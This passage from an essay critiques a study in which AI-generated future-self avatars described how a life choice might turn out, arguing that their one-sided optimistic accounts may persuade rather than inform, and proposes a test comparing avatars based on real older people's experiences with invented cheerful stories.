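A new option can inform a choice, because the participant can judge it by the values she already has. It is less clear that the avatars' accounts of their lives do so. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed them to show how each choice could turn out well, and the model had no information about how it would turn out. Someone who met only one avatar heard a one-sided case in her own voice. Talking through a decision may still have reminded people of what they cared about, but the avatar groups didn't improve more than the control group on measures of inner conflict about the decision or sense of control. The study recorded what people intended straight afterwards, not what they later did.

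Researchers could test whether avatars inform people or just persuade them by basing some on the accounts of older people who had taken the same path, including their regrets, and others on cheerful stories invented by a model. If both kinds influenced people equally, accuracy would be making little difference. Even an accurate avatar could mislead Ana if it told her only that it was glad, because at 64 she might be equally glad whether or not she had had a child. She would learn more from hearing how she would spend her evenings in each case and how her values would have changed since she was 34.
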